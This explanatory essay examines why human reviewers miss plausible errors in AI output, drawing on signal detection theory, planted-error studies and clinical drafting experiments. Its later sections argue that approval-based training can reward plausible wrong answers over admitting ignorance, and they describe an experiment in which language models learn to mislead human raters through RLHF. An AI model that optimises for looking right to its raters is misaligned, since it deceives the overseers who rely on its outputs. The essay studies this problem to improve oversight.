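# Why plausible AI errors pass human review, and what that means for oversight

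## How a reviewer tells right from wrong, and how misses are counted

In human review of AI output, a reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for such oversight where the stakes are high. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that this oversight depends on reviewers reliably detecting errors. Experiments in medicine, publishing and software show that reviewers miss many errors, especially those that look right.

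Suppose a patient on a blood thinner writes to a clinic to ask which painkiller to buy for a sore knee. An AI system drafts a reply, and a physician can send it, change it or discard it. If the draft recommends ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in someone on a blood thinner, stopping it is a catch and sending it is a miss. If the draft correctly suggests paracetamol, holding it back as unsafe is a false alarm and sending it is a correct acceptance. The next section describes an experiment on this kind of task.

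The catch rate and the miss rate are shares of the erroneous drafts, so they add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is a share of the correct drafts. A physician with a 20% miss rate lets through one in five erroneous drafts. The share of replies to patients that are wrong also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all drafts that contain an error.

Counting misses requires an agreed standard too. A wrong drug is plainly an error, but it is harder to classify an accurate reply that leaves out the advice to come in for an examination. Langer and colleagues raise the same difficulty for unfair outputs, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count a miss.

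### Suspicion and the threshold

The physician has only cues to whether a draft is wrong, such as a dose that seems high, a drug that does not fit the patient's chart, or a claim they don't recognise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for such cues and analyses it with signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book. The theory combines all the cues into a single number, which we can call suspicion. Wrong drafts raise more suspicion than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine.

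In the simplest version, the suspicion that correct outputs raise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The suspicion that erroneous outputs raise follows the same curve shifted up by d′ ("d-prime"), written N(d′,1). This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity, which measures how far apart correct and erroneous outputs look to them, in standard deviations. The reviewer flags every output that raises more suspicion than a threshold c, called the criterion.

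Both error rates follow from these two numbers. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the point z, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. A wrong output slips through when its suspicion falls below c. Its curve has its centre at d′, so the threshold sits c − d′ standard deviations from that centre. A correct output causes a false alarm when its suspicion lands above c. Hence:

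miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

Suppose d′ is 2.5 and c is 1.5. The miss rate is Φ(1.5 − 2.5) = Φ(−1), or about 16%. The false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1.5), or about 7%. This physician therefore sends about 16 of every 100 wrong drafts and holds back about 7 of every 100 correct ones.

When d′ = 0, the two curves coincide, so the reviewer flags right and wrong drafts equally often wherever the threshold lies. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which describes the same model, states that the detector cannot distinguish signal from noise in this case. The model simplifies by giving the two curves equal spread. Some real errors are glaring and others nearly invisible, so a reviewer's d′ is best read as a summary for one kind of error in one kind of material.

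### Why sensitivity and criterion must stay apart

A few combinations show how differently the two numbers act.

| Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 7% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 31% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 31% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 7% |

Two of these reviewers miss 31% of errors, for different reasons. The one with d′ = 2.5 and c = 2.0 sees the difference between right and wrong drafts well enough but seldom acts on it. If that reviewer becomes readier to flag and moves c down to 1.5, misses fall to 16% while false alarms rise only to 7%. The reviewer with d′ = 1.5 can also get down to 16% misses, but only by lowering c to 0.5, which means flagging 31% of all correct drafts. An instruction to be more careful would help the first reviewer and swamp the second in false alarms. The second needs better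 evidence, for instance the patient's medication list next to the draft, or more knowledge of the drugs concerned. (The best place for c also depends on how rare errors are, which a later section works out.)

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) illustrates how one of the two can change while everything else stays the same. In the experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw yes-or-no recommendations, generated with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, that were right 70% of the time. Two of those three also got explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

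Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the type of assistance had no significant main effect on sensitivity (d′). But the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations than among people working alone, so those participants declared a theme present on less evidence. Someone who measured only accuracy would have missed this shift. The group without recommendations had a criterion close to that of people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. The participants were lay people who each did 20 word puzzles, looking for a theme rather than an error, so I would not assume the shift would be the same size in a clinic.

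Approval rates are even less informative. In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each case in which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. Such a log is useful and yields an approval rate, but that rate does not determine d′ or c. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The physician from the worked case flags 42 of the wrong drafts and 63 of the correct ones, and approves the other 895. A colleague who holds back 105 drafts at random also approves 895. The physician lets 8 errors through, while the colleague lets through about 45. An approval rate of 99% is equally hard to interpret, because it could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is reading them.

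### Measuring catches with planted errors

A physician who sends a wrong reply believes it is right, so nobody records the miss when it happens. Some misses surface later through harm or complaint, but nobody knows what fraction. To count misses, researchers take material they believe to be sound and insert errors they have listed in advance. They give the result to people who would normally check such material and count how many of these seeded errors each person flags. The false alarm rate is how often people flag the sound material.

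From the two rates one can work back to the reviewer. With Φ⁻¹ as the reverse of Φ, turning a share back into a position on the curve:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

c = −Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

We can recover d′ = 2.5 and c = 1.5 from a catch rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 7%. Some researchers instead measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves, which subtracts half of d′ and gives c = 0.25 here. Published values of c are therefore comparable only when they use the same convention.

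*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the midpoint version for a workplace test in which candidates check an AI assistant's draft. Scoring only the errors caught would reward suspicion, since a candidate could catch them all by flagging every sentence. The test therefore places true but surprising statements beside the errors and scores those as well. When the researchers instructed the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. A program now inserts the errors after the model has replied, using types that earlier studies found to be common in machine-written summaries, such as content the source does not contain.

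Reviewers are hard to score when there are only a few planted errors. If a reviewer catches them all, the formula for d′ gives infinity, so Peh and colleagues add one half to the number of catches and one to the number of planted errors, which turns eight out of eight into 94%. Chance affects the score more than this correction does. A reviewer who catches six of eight errors has a measured catch rate of 75%, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Averages over hundreds of reviewers are much more reliable than any one reviewer's score.

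### How many errors people catch in human work

Medical journals have used this method to test their own peer reviewers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight, a catch rate of about 25%. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports raised that rate.

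*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial at the BMJ, in which reviewers did slightly better. The 607 reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Some reviewers had training after the first paper, but it had little effect. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection named it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

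These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed. A peer reviewer reports to an editor and has no duty to list every fault, so one who finds two fatal flaws may well stop there. A catch rate alone also doesn't separate a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. Catching 29% of errors fits a reviewer with a d′ of about 0.9 who objects to 7% of sound passages equally as well as one with a d′ of about 1.9 who objects to fewer than 1%.

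People catch a larger share of errors in spreadsheets than in peer review. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63%, in line with earlier studies of spreadsheets and program code. Panko later tallied eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants in total and also got 63%. One plausible reason for the gap with peer review is that an inspector can recompute a spreadsheet cell by cell, whereas many faults in a trial report are omissions or design problems that can't be found by checking single lines. The inspectors also only had to find errors, while peer reviewers have to judge the paper as a whole.

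The students then met in groups of three to pool the errors they had found, and the catch rate rose to 83%. The groups found no new errors, and one left out an error that a member had found. If every error had been equally hard to see, three independent inspectors who each caught 63% should together have caught about 95%. The shortfall suggests that members of a group tended to miss the same errors, and Panko did find that some types were especially hard to detect. He also found that the students were overconfident when they inspected alone.

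### Whether planted errors give a fair measure

All of these numbers rest on errors that researchers invented, which may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Software engineers have studied this using automated tests instead of human reviewers. Andrews and colleagues (2005) found that faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults generated by a program making small changes to the code behaved much like real ones. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* later compared 32,002 program-generated faults with 144 real ones, looking at how many tests failed and why, but found that only 9.92% of the generated faults were strongly coupled to a real one. Invented errors could therefore bias these numbers in either direction, depending on who makes the errors and how.

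Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on the document around it. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a trial report, identical except that one described a positive finding and the other no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version, according to the summary in the European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). A researcher who plants the same mistake in a paper with a less welcome finding will therefore measure a different catch rate.

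Natural errors are harder to use than planted ones because nobody has a complete list of them. For *FLAWS*, a collection of 713 papers with planted errors for testing language models, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) considered using withdrawn papers but noted that withdrawal notices often do not specify the exact error. They instead had language models rewrite passages so that a central claim no longer held, and then filtered out the trivial changes.

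Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, did use natural errors. They chose a published trial of stem cells for heart failure in which they had found, after long analysis, 37 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true. They asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. The readers found two more, but the average reader missed 95.3% of the 39, and 62% of readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy. No reader noticed that a figure implied a negative score for one patient on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

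Half of these readers were medical students, the median reading time was 20 minutes, and many later said they had been looking at the trial's results rather than searching for contradictions. The drop from 30% to 5% therefore can't be read as the difference between planted and natural errors. Readers also varied widely in how many discrepancies they found. If every reader had been equally likely to spot each discrepancy, only about 15% would have found none. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

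More recent figures for unplanted flaws are closer to those from the BMJ trial. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, human reviews caught 31% of the critical flaws in a common pool and 25% of the minor ones. Such a pool leaves out any flaw that no reviewer raised, so the true catch rate is presumably lower. These figures only roughly match those for planted errors, but they make it hard to blame the low catch rates on artificial errors alone.

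Airport security offers the most direct check on whether planted errors measure real detection, because screeners meet planted threats during their ordinary work. The X-ray machine projects artificial images of weapons and other prohibited items into passengers' bags and records whether the screener responds. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of images that represent the items screeners must find. In a 2025 paper from CASRA, a Swiss centre for research on security screening, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reasonably reliable score, provided the images were hard enough. The scores also predicted how screeners did in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Planted errors can evidently track the detection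 of real objects when they are numerous and difficult, but eight errors in one document are far fewer than the 100 or so images behind each screener's score.

Reviewers who know they are being watched may try harder than usual, which would make measured catch rates too high. Godlee and colleagues tested this by sending the paper to one of their five groups as a routine request from the journal, without saying that it was part of a study. The groups showed no statistically significant differences, although with some 40 reports in each, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The result may not apply to a physician clearing an inbox, who has patients to answer, because peer reviewers always know that their task is to find faults. For people who review AI decisions at work, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives its reviewers deliberately misleading information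 to see whether their input is meaningful.

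## How fluency and plausibility hide an error

A 120-word draft reply can contain a dozen claims. In the worked case, they cover which drugs the patient takes, which painkiller suits a sore knee, how much is safe and when to call back. Checking every claim would take the physician longer than writing the reply unaided, so the physician reads quickly and slows down where something looks off. Typical signs are clumsy wording, a sentence that contradicts an earlier one, a hedge where the writer should be sure, or a dose outside the usual range.

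*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how they recognise hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Among users who had come across any, 58% named poor content quality as the key sign, and 5% said they relied on intuition and common sense. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". That caution is justified, because people can only report the errors they noticed.

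A reviewer who suspects an error still has to check for it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) treats suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it as three separate things. Suppose the physician suspects 40% of the wrong drafts, and looking at the patient's chart exposes the error in 80% of those. The physician then catches 32% of the wrong drafts (0.4 × 0.8). Plausible wording lowers the 40%. A quicker way to open the chart would raise the 80% but wouldn't help with drafts that never looked suspicious. Nearly every study in the paper's review measured reliance and few measured suspicion, so a low catch rate in this literature rarely shows which step failed.

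### Why polish is a poor guide to accuracy

Surface signs help reviewers spot errors in human writing because people usually learn a subject's facts and its phrasing together. A medical student who does not know which painkillers are safe with a blood thinner will often hedge, misuse a term or leave out the dose. A language model can write confident clinical prose even when its facts are wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts an error as plausible if the model expresses no uncertainty, because a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. The paper does not use fluency as the test because nearly every output of a current model is fluent.

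AI-drafted replies to patients also show a gap between style and substance. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that, in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, AI drafts often missed clinical context. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one", said Sarah Preum, one of the researchers.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2023) compared 2,000 answers to programming questions from an early version of ChatGPT with the answers people had written on the forum Stack Overflow. ChatGPT used 83% fewer fillers such as "you know", 55% fewer hesitations such as "er", and 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps". It used no more words expressing certainty than people did, so its answers seem to have looked confident mainly because they contained fewer signs of doubt.

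The researchers also checked 517 answers by hand and found errors in 52%, though that rate applies to a 2023 model, not current ones. Of the errors in the model's code, 48% were logic errors and only 2% were syntax errors, which a programmer's tools flag automatically.

### Easy reading and near misses in psychology

Psychologists call the ease of reading something processing fluency, and have known for decades that it affects judgements of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Few people know where Osorno is, so participants had little besides legibility to judge by. They judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at about the chance rate.

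People who know a subject can still be misled by fluency. Repetition, like fluent writing, makes a statement easier to process, and *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repeated falsehoods seemed truer even to participants who knew the right answer.

People probably learn from experience to judge statements that are easy to process as true. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on material in which such statements tended to be false, and the participants began to judge them false. Reviewers of AI drafts could in principle unlearn the habit the same way, but they would need to find out which of the drafts they approved were wrong, and they seldom do.

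These experiments changed the colour or familiarity of a statement but not its content. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, changed the content by asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. This mistake, now called the Moses illusion, depends on how closely the wrong word resembles the right one. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water. Hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Nixon instead.

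Language models make substitutions of this kind. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". Both words are ordinary grades of the disease, so the sentence reads normally, but the wrong grade could lead to the wrong treatment. Writing ibuprofen in place of paracetamol is a similar error, since both are common over-the-counter painkillers. A physician would notice a draft that recommended insulin for a sore knee, because insulin is not a treatment for pain.

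Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, looked for signs of this failure in brain activity. They showed 27 people an image and then a model's sentence about it, one word at a time, while recording their brains' electrical activity. Half of the 120 sentences contained something false, and participants judged 84% of all sentences correctly. False words they caught drew a stronger response than correct words in the first 280 milliseconds, in signals associated with attention, and again after 550 milliseconds, in a signal associated with re-evaluation. The response to false words they missed did not differ significantly from the response to correct words.

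This fits the idea that a plausible error never triggers a closer look, but the evidence is weak because each participant missed only about seven false sentences, and may have missed some of them through inattention rather than because they were plausible.

If people check text less carefully when it is easy to read, making it harder to read might help them catch errors. Early studies seemed to support this. In a small sample, Song and Schwarz (2008) found that printing the Moses question in a hard-to-read font cut the share of people who missed the error from roughly nine in ten to about half. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three trick arithmetic problems. With a clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% with a hard-to-read one.

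The second result did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled it with 16 replication attempts and found no effect on the share of problems solved. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a replication project across dozens of laboratories, repeated another of Alter's experiments, on logical reasoning, with thousands of people and also found no benefit. Printing AI drafts in a hard-to-read font is therefore unlikely to help. Real signs of error, such as a contradiction, may still help because, unlike a font, they carry information about whether the draft is right.

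### Tests on AI text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation. The 301 participants, recruited from the general public, each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions ranged from trivia to professional exams, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

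The researchers scored participants by how often they gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, across every pairing of the two. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored 75% to 78%. In the bell-curve model, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the participants and about 1 for the models. The internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' errors that was missing from their explanations.

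A further experiment compared explanations of about 100 words, explanations of about 30 words, and a single sentence giving the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% for the long explanations and 57% for the single sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant). Participants judged answers less likely to be correct when the model wrote "I am not sure", and they became better at telling right from wrong when such phrases were matched to the model's internal probability. So people use signs of doubt when they are present, but ordinary explanations contain too few that track accuracy.

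Biro and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly the worked case in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of these, and only one corrected all four. When surveyed, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

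Physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts but sent only 35–45% unedited. In many cases, then, a physician edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would be misled.

In the user study by Kabir and colleagues, 12 programmers, mostly students, could search the web and run the code, and they also saw a human answer to each question. They still failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. Asked why, seven mentioned its logical explanations and its comprehensive, readable solutions. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in about a third of comparisons, and 77% of those ChatGPT answers were wrong.

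*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators reach such judgements. Three members of the research team rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They tended to reward length and the number of references, whether or not the references were relevant. For the last round, the researchers wrote questions about things that do not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. When asked what the charter had changed, one chatbot correctly replied that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in this field. The researchers judged that list speculative and misleading, yet none of the evaluators reported a problem. The study does not report how often evaluators missed errors, and three academics who knew its purpose are a poor sample of reviewers. It does show that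 people can judge an answer by its appearance even when their only task is to assess it.

### Two ways to miss more errors

In the worked case, plausibility can raise the miss rate by lowering d′ or by making the physician less suspicious of every draft.

Suppose first that wrong drafts come to look much more like correct ones, so d′ falls from 2.5 to 1, while the physician keeps the criterion at c = 1.5. The miss rate rises from 16% to Φ(1.5 − 1) = Φ(0.5), or 69%. The false alarm rate stays at 7% because the correct drafts haven't changed. The work feels the same to the physician, who holds back about as many correct drafts as before, but more than four times as many errors go out. To get misses down to 16% again, the physician would have to lower c to 0 and flag half of all correct drafts.

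If polish instead makes every draft more convincing, whether right or wrong, d′ stays at 2.5 and the effect is the same as raising the criterion, so reviewers miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms. Long explanations had this kind of effect in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. They raised people's confidence without changing how well people told right from wrong.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides evidence that reviewers are less able to detect errors when the errors are smaller. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off, and 26 of these planted errors were valid. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not that some errors were planted. They caught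 29% of the smallest errors, 41% of the medium-sized ones and 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores.

With the formulas from the previous section, those rates give a d′ of about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4. The smaller the error, the less it stood out, even to people who had already watched the video and scored it themselves. Size is only a proxy for plausibility, though, and missing a small scoring error also does less harm than missing a large one. In medicine, changing a single word can swap one common painkiller for another and cause a serious bleed.

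Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed two-thirds of the errors, close to the 69% in the worked case. Without a false alarm rate, we cannot tell whether they had low sensitivity or a high criterion.

### False details, flawed inferences and omissions

Errors also differ in what a reviewer has to do to find them. The reply about the sore knee could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Kind of error | In the draft | What would expose it |
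| --- | --- | --- |
| False detail | It recommends ibuprofen as safe for this patient. | Comparing the drug with the patient's medication list |
| Flawed inference | It notes correctly that the last clotting test was in range, and concludes that a few days of ibuprofen add no risk. | Knowing that ibuprofen promotes bleeding in ways this test does not measure |
| Omission | It suggests paracetamol but never asks whether the knee is swollen, which can mean bleeding into the joint. | Having one's own idea of what a safe reply must contain |

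A false detail is visible on the page, so a reviewer who doubts it can look it up, but it may give no reason for doubt. AI scribes turn recorded consultations into medical records. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that two of three commercial scribes wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls, in which no examination can take place. Such an entry looks normal to anyone who has forgotten that the consultation was by phone.

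A reviewer can look up every stated fact, find it correct and still approve a wrong conclusion if the inference is flawed. Kabir and colleagues found that 54% of ChatGPT's wrong answers contained conceptual errors, in which it misunderstood the question, and 36% contained factual errors. There is little direct evidence on how often people miss flawed inferences in AI text. In the heart failure trial from the previous section, the average reader missed 95% of the contradictions, which can likewise be found only by comparing two statements.

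Omissions are common in AI summaries, and a long, detailed note can easily give the impression that nothing is missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewing 147 AI-generated chart summaries flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. The clinicians may have missed other omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that even detailed notes often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms they had reported.

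The signs of error described so far are all properties of text, so an omission shows none of them. To notice an omission, the reviewer must already expect the missing item. In visual search, too, people find it harder to notice an absence than a presence. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, found that people quickly spot a circle with a line through it among plain circles, but take much longer to find a plain circle among circles with lines.

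Language models that check other models' work show most clearly that omissions are harder to catch than added or altered content. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and counted how often an AI judge gave the flawed copy the lower score. Chance would be 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79–94% when the error was added or altered content, but only 50–63% when it was an omission. Even the best design stayed close to chance when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note.

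In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), two small models reviewing answer lists caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had added, but only 10% and 15% of the entries that researchers had removed. A larger model found 38% of the missing entries but also proposed more than five unsupported additions per list that was already complete.

On present evidence, AI judges clearly miss omissions most, but Biro's physicians did not. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the catch rate for every faulty draft was between 25% and 35%. Fox and colleagues note that physicians caught omissions and factual errors about equally often, and suggest that the blindness to omissions is specific to AI judges. One possible reason is that an experienced physician already has a reply in mind before reading the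 draft, and so is more likely to notice a missing warning. Four drafts are too few to settle whether human reviewers differ from AI judges in this way, and nobody has established which errors human reviewers miss most.

### Plausibility, difficulty, time and expertise

A reviewer can miss a plausible error for reasons unrelated to its wording. They may not know the subject, the claim may be hard to check, or they may be in a hurry.

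Lack of knowledge probably explains much of the result from Steyvers and colleagues. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Someone who knows no physics can barely tell right physics answers from wrong ones (a d′ near zero), however they are written. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students recognise obvious errors in familiar material and miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects, a comparison that mixes the difficulty of the error with the student's ignorance. Six of Kabir's 12 programmers blamed their own lack of expertise, but the study found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the wrong answers. With 12 participants, it could have missed a substantial link.

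The physicians and the teaching experts missed many errors in their own fields, so expertise does not solve the problem. Neither experiment measured how much plausibility contributed to those misses. Biro and colleagues did not compare polished drafts with clumsy ones, or vary how much time physicians had. Reviewers evidently miss errors at a similar rate in human writing, since peer reviewers at the BMJ missed about 70% of the major errors planted in papers written by people, roughly the share that the physicians missed in AI drafts.

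The experiment on explanation length best isolates the effect of wording, because it held the questions constant and balanced the styles across them. It shows that longer explanations make people more confident. But the participants were lay people who couldn't look anything up, so the effect of length on a physician who can check a chart is unknown.

A cleaner test would put the same error into a fluent draft and a clumsy one, give comparable physicians the same time for each, and include correct drafts in both styles. The correct drafts would help distinguish two explanations. If fluency lowers suspicion in general, physicians should miss more errors in fluent drafts and also raise fewer false alarms about correct ones. If fluency hides the error itself, they should miss more errors but raise just as many false alarms.

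## Why the errors that reach reviewers tend to be plausible

A physician who reviews AI drafts sees only some of the errors the system makes. The model's developers will have trained away many of the mistakes their testers noticed, software may block a draft that omits the dose, and a nurse may discard one that contradicts itself. These steps work best on obvious errors, so the errors that reach the physician are likely to be more plausible than the average error, and people catch plausible errors least often.

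### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts contain 100 errors. Eighty are clumsy, such as a garbled dose, and 20 are plausible, such as ibuprofen in place of paracetamol. An automatic check catches 95% of the clumsy errors and 20% of the plausible ones before the drafts reach the physician. At the miss rates worked out earlier for d′ values of 2.5 and 1, the physician misses 16% of the clumsy errors that remain and 69% of the plausible ones.

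| | Clumsy | Plausible | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the drafts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors that pass the filter | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Errors the physician misses without the filter | 12.8 | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| Errors the physician misses with the filter | 0.6 | 11.0 | 11.7 |

The filter raises the plausible share of the errors from 20% to 80%. The physician's overall miss rate rises from 27% to 58%, even though they are still just as good at catching each kind of error. Patients still benefit, because about 12 errors reach them instead of 27. Only 20 errors pass the filter, so even a physician who approved everything unread would let through fewer errors than a careful one working without the filter.

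A weaker filter might not reduce the number of errors that reach patients. Suppose it caught half the clumsy errors and none of the plausible ones, letting 60 errors through. If the physician came to rely on the filter and missed 45% of those, about as many errors would reach patients as with no filter.

A clinic that tracked only the physician's catch rate would see it fall from 73% to 42% after installing the first filter. The drop would not mean that the physician had become careless or that the filter was doing harm, though the managers might conclude either.

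The more unevenly the filter works, the more the mix of errors shifts. The drafts start with one plausible error for every four clumsy ones. The filter lets through 80% of the plausible errors and 5% of the clumsy ones, so four plausible errors remain for every clumsy one. A filter that let through equal shares of both would leave the mix unchanged.

Some filters could make the remaining errors less plausible. A program that compares every drug in a draft with the patient's medication list might catch 80% of the plausible errors but only 50% of the clumsy ones. It would remove 56 errors, compared with 80 for the first filter, but only four of the 44 left would be plausible, and the physician would miss about 9 errors instead of 12. A filter helps most when it catches what the reviewer would miss, which is a reason to be wary of AI checkers that share the author's blind spots.

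The arithmetic is sound, so the case for this route depends on whether real filters catch conspicuous errors more often than plausible ones. This is close to true by design for spell-checkers, syntax checks and rules about missing fields, because they look only at form. There is also some evidence from human checking, as Panko's spreadsheet experiment suggested that different inspectors tend to miss the same errors. Errors that survive one human check are evidently harder than average for the next person to catch, though the reason may be something other than plausibility, such as an obscure formula.

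A direct test would measure reviewers' miss rates on the same drafts with and without a filter. It would also show whether those rates stay the same once a filter has made errors rare. The example assumes they do, and the next section covers reasons to doubt that.

### How training for approval can reward looking right

Training changes which errors a model makes, before any filter acts on a finished draft. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Correctness affects the result only as far as the raters notice it and the reward model learns to predict it.

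Suppose the raters judge drafts as the physician does, approving 93% of correct drafts, 69% of drafts with a plausible error and 16% of drafts with a clumsy one. When the model can find the right answer, training favours it, because correct drafts earn the most approval. When it can't, replacing a clumsy error with a plausible one raises approval from 16% to 69% without making the draft more accurate. Training would favour admitting ignorance only if raters approved of such admissions more than 69% of the time.

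Training pushes a model most strongly towards plausible errors when the model cannot find the right answer and raters cannot check the answer it gives. If raters approved plausible errors as often as correct answers, training would favour both equally.

### An experiment on approval and correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small language models on two tasks. The first came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

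The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the reviewers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

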